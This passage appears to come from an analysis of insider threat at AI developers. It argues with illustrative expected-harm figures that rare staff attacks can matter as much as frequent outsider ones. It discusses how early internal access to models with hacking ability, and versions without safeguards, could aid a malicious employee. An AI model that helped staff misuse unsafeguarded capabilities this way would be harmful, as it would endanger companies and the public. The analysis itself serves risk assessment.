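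Expected harm is the frequency of an event multiplied by the average damage it causes. Suppose outsiders carry out 2,000 attacks a year that cause $500,000 of damage each, for a total of $1 billion. If staff carry out one attack every 20 years that causes $20 billion of damage, the expected harm is also $1 billion a year. These figures are invented too, but they show that a low frequency alone doesn't determine how much developers should spend on preventing staff attacks.

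Staff might do more damage because they can use stronger models before anyone else. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. During that time, an employee could use the model to look for flaws while defenders had no comparable model to help find them. Even after the public release, a version without safeguards might be more useful to an attacker than the public one.

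However, staff access is a special danger only to the extent that it makes extra damage possible. If an engineer uses an internal model to steal $1 million from a company they could have robbed just as easily with a public model, the access has added little. The advantage of access also shrinks as competitors release similar models and defenders fix the flaws those models find. It would be largest for an employee with an unusually capable model, no safeguards and enough time to use it without interference.

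The public record is particularly uninformative about rare, severe attacks. If one occurs every 20 years on average, a given year has a 95% chance of having none, even if every attack becomes public.
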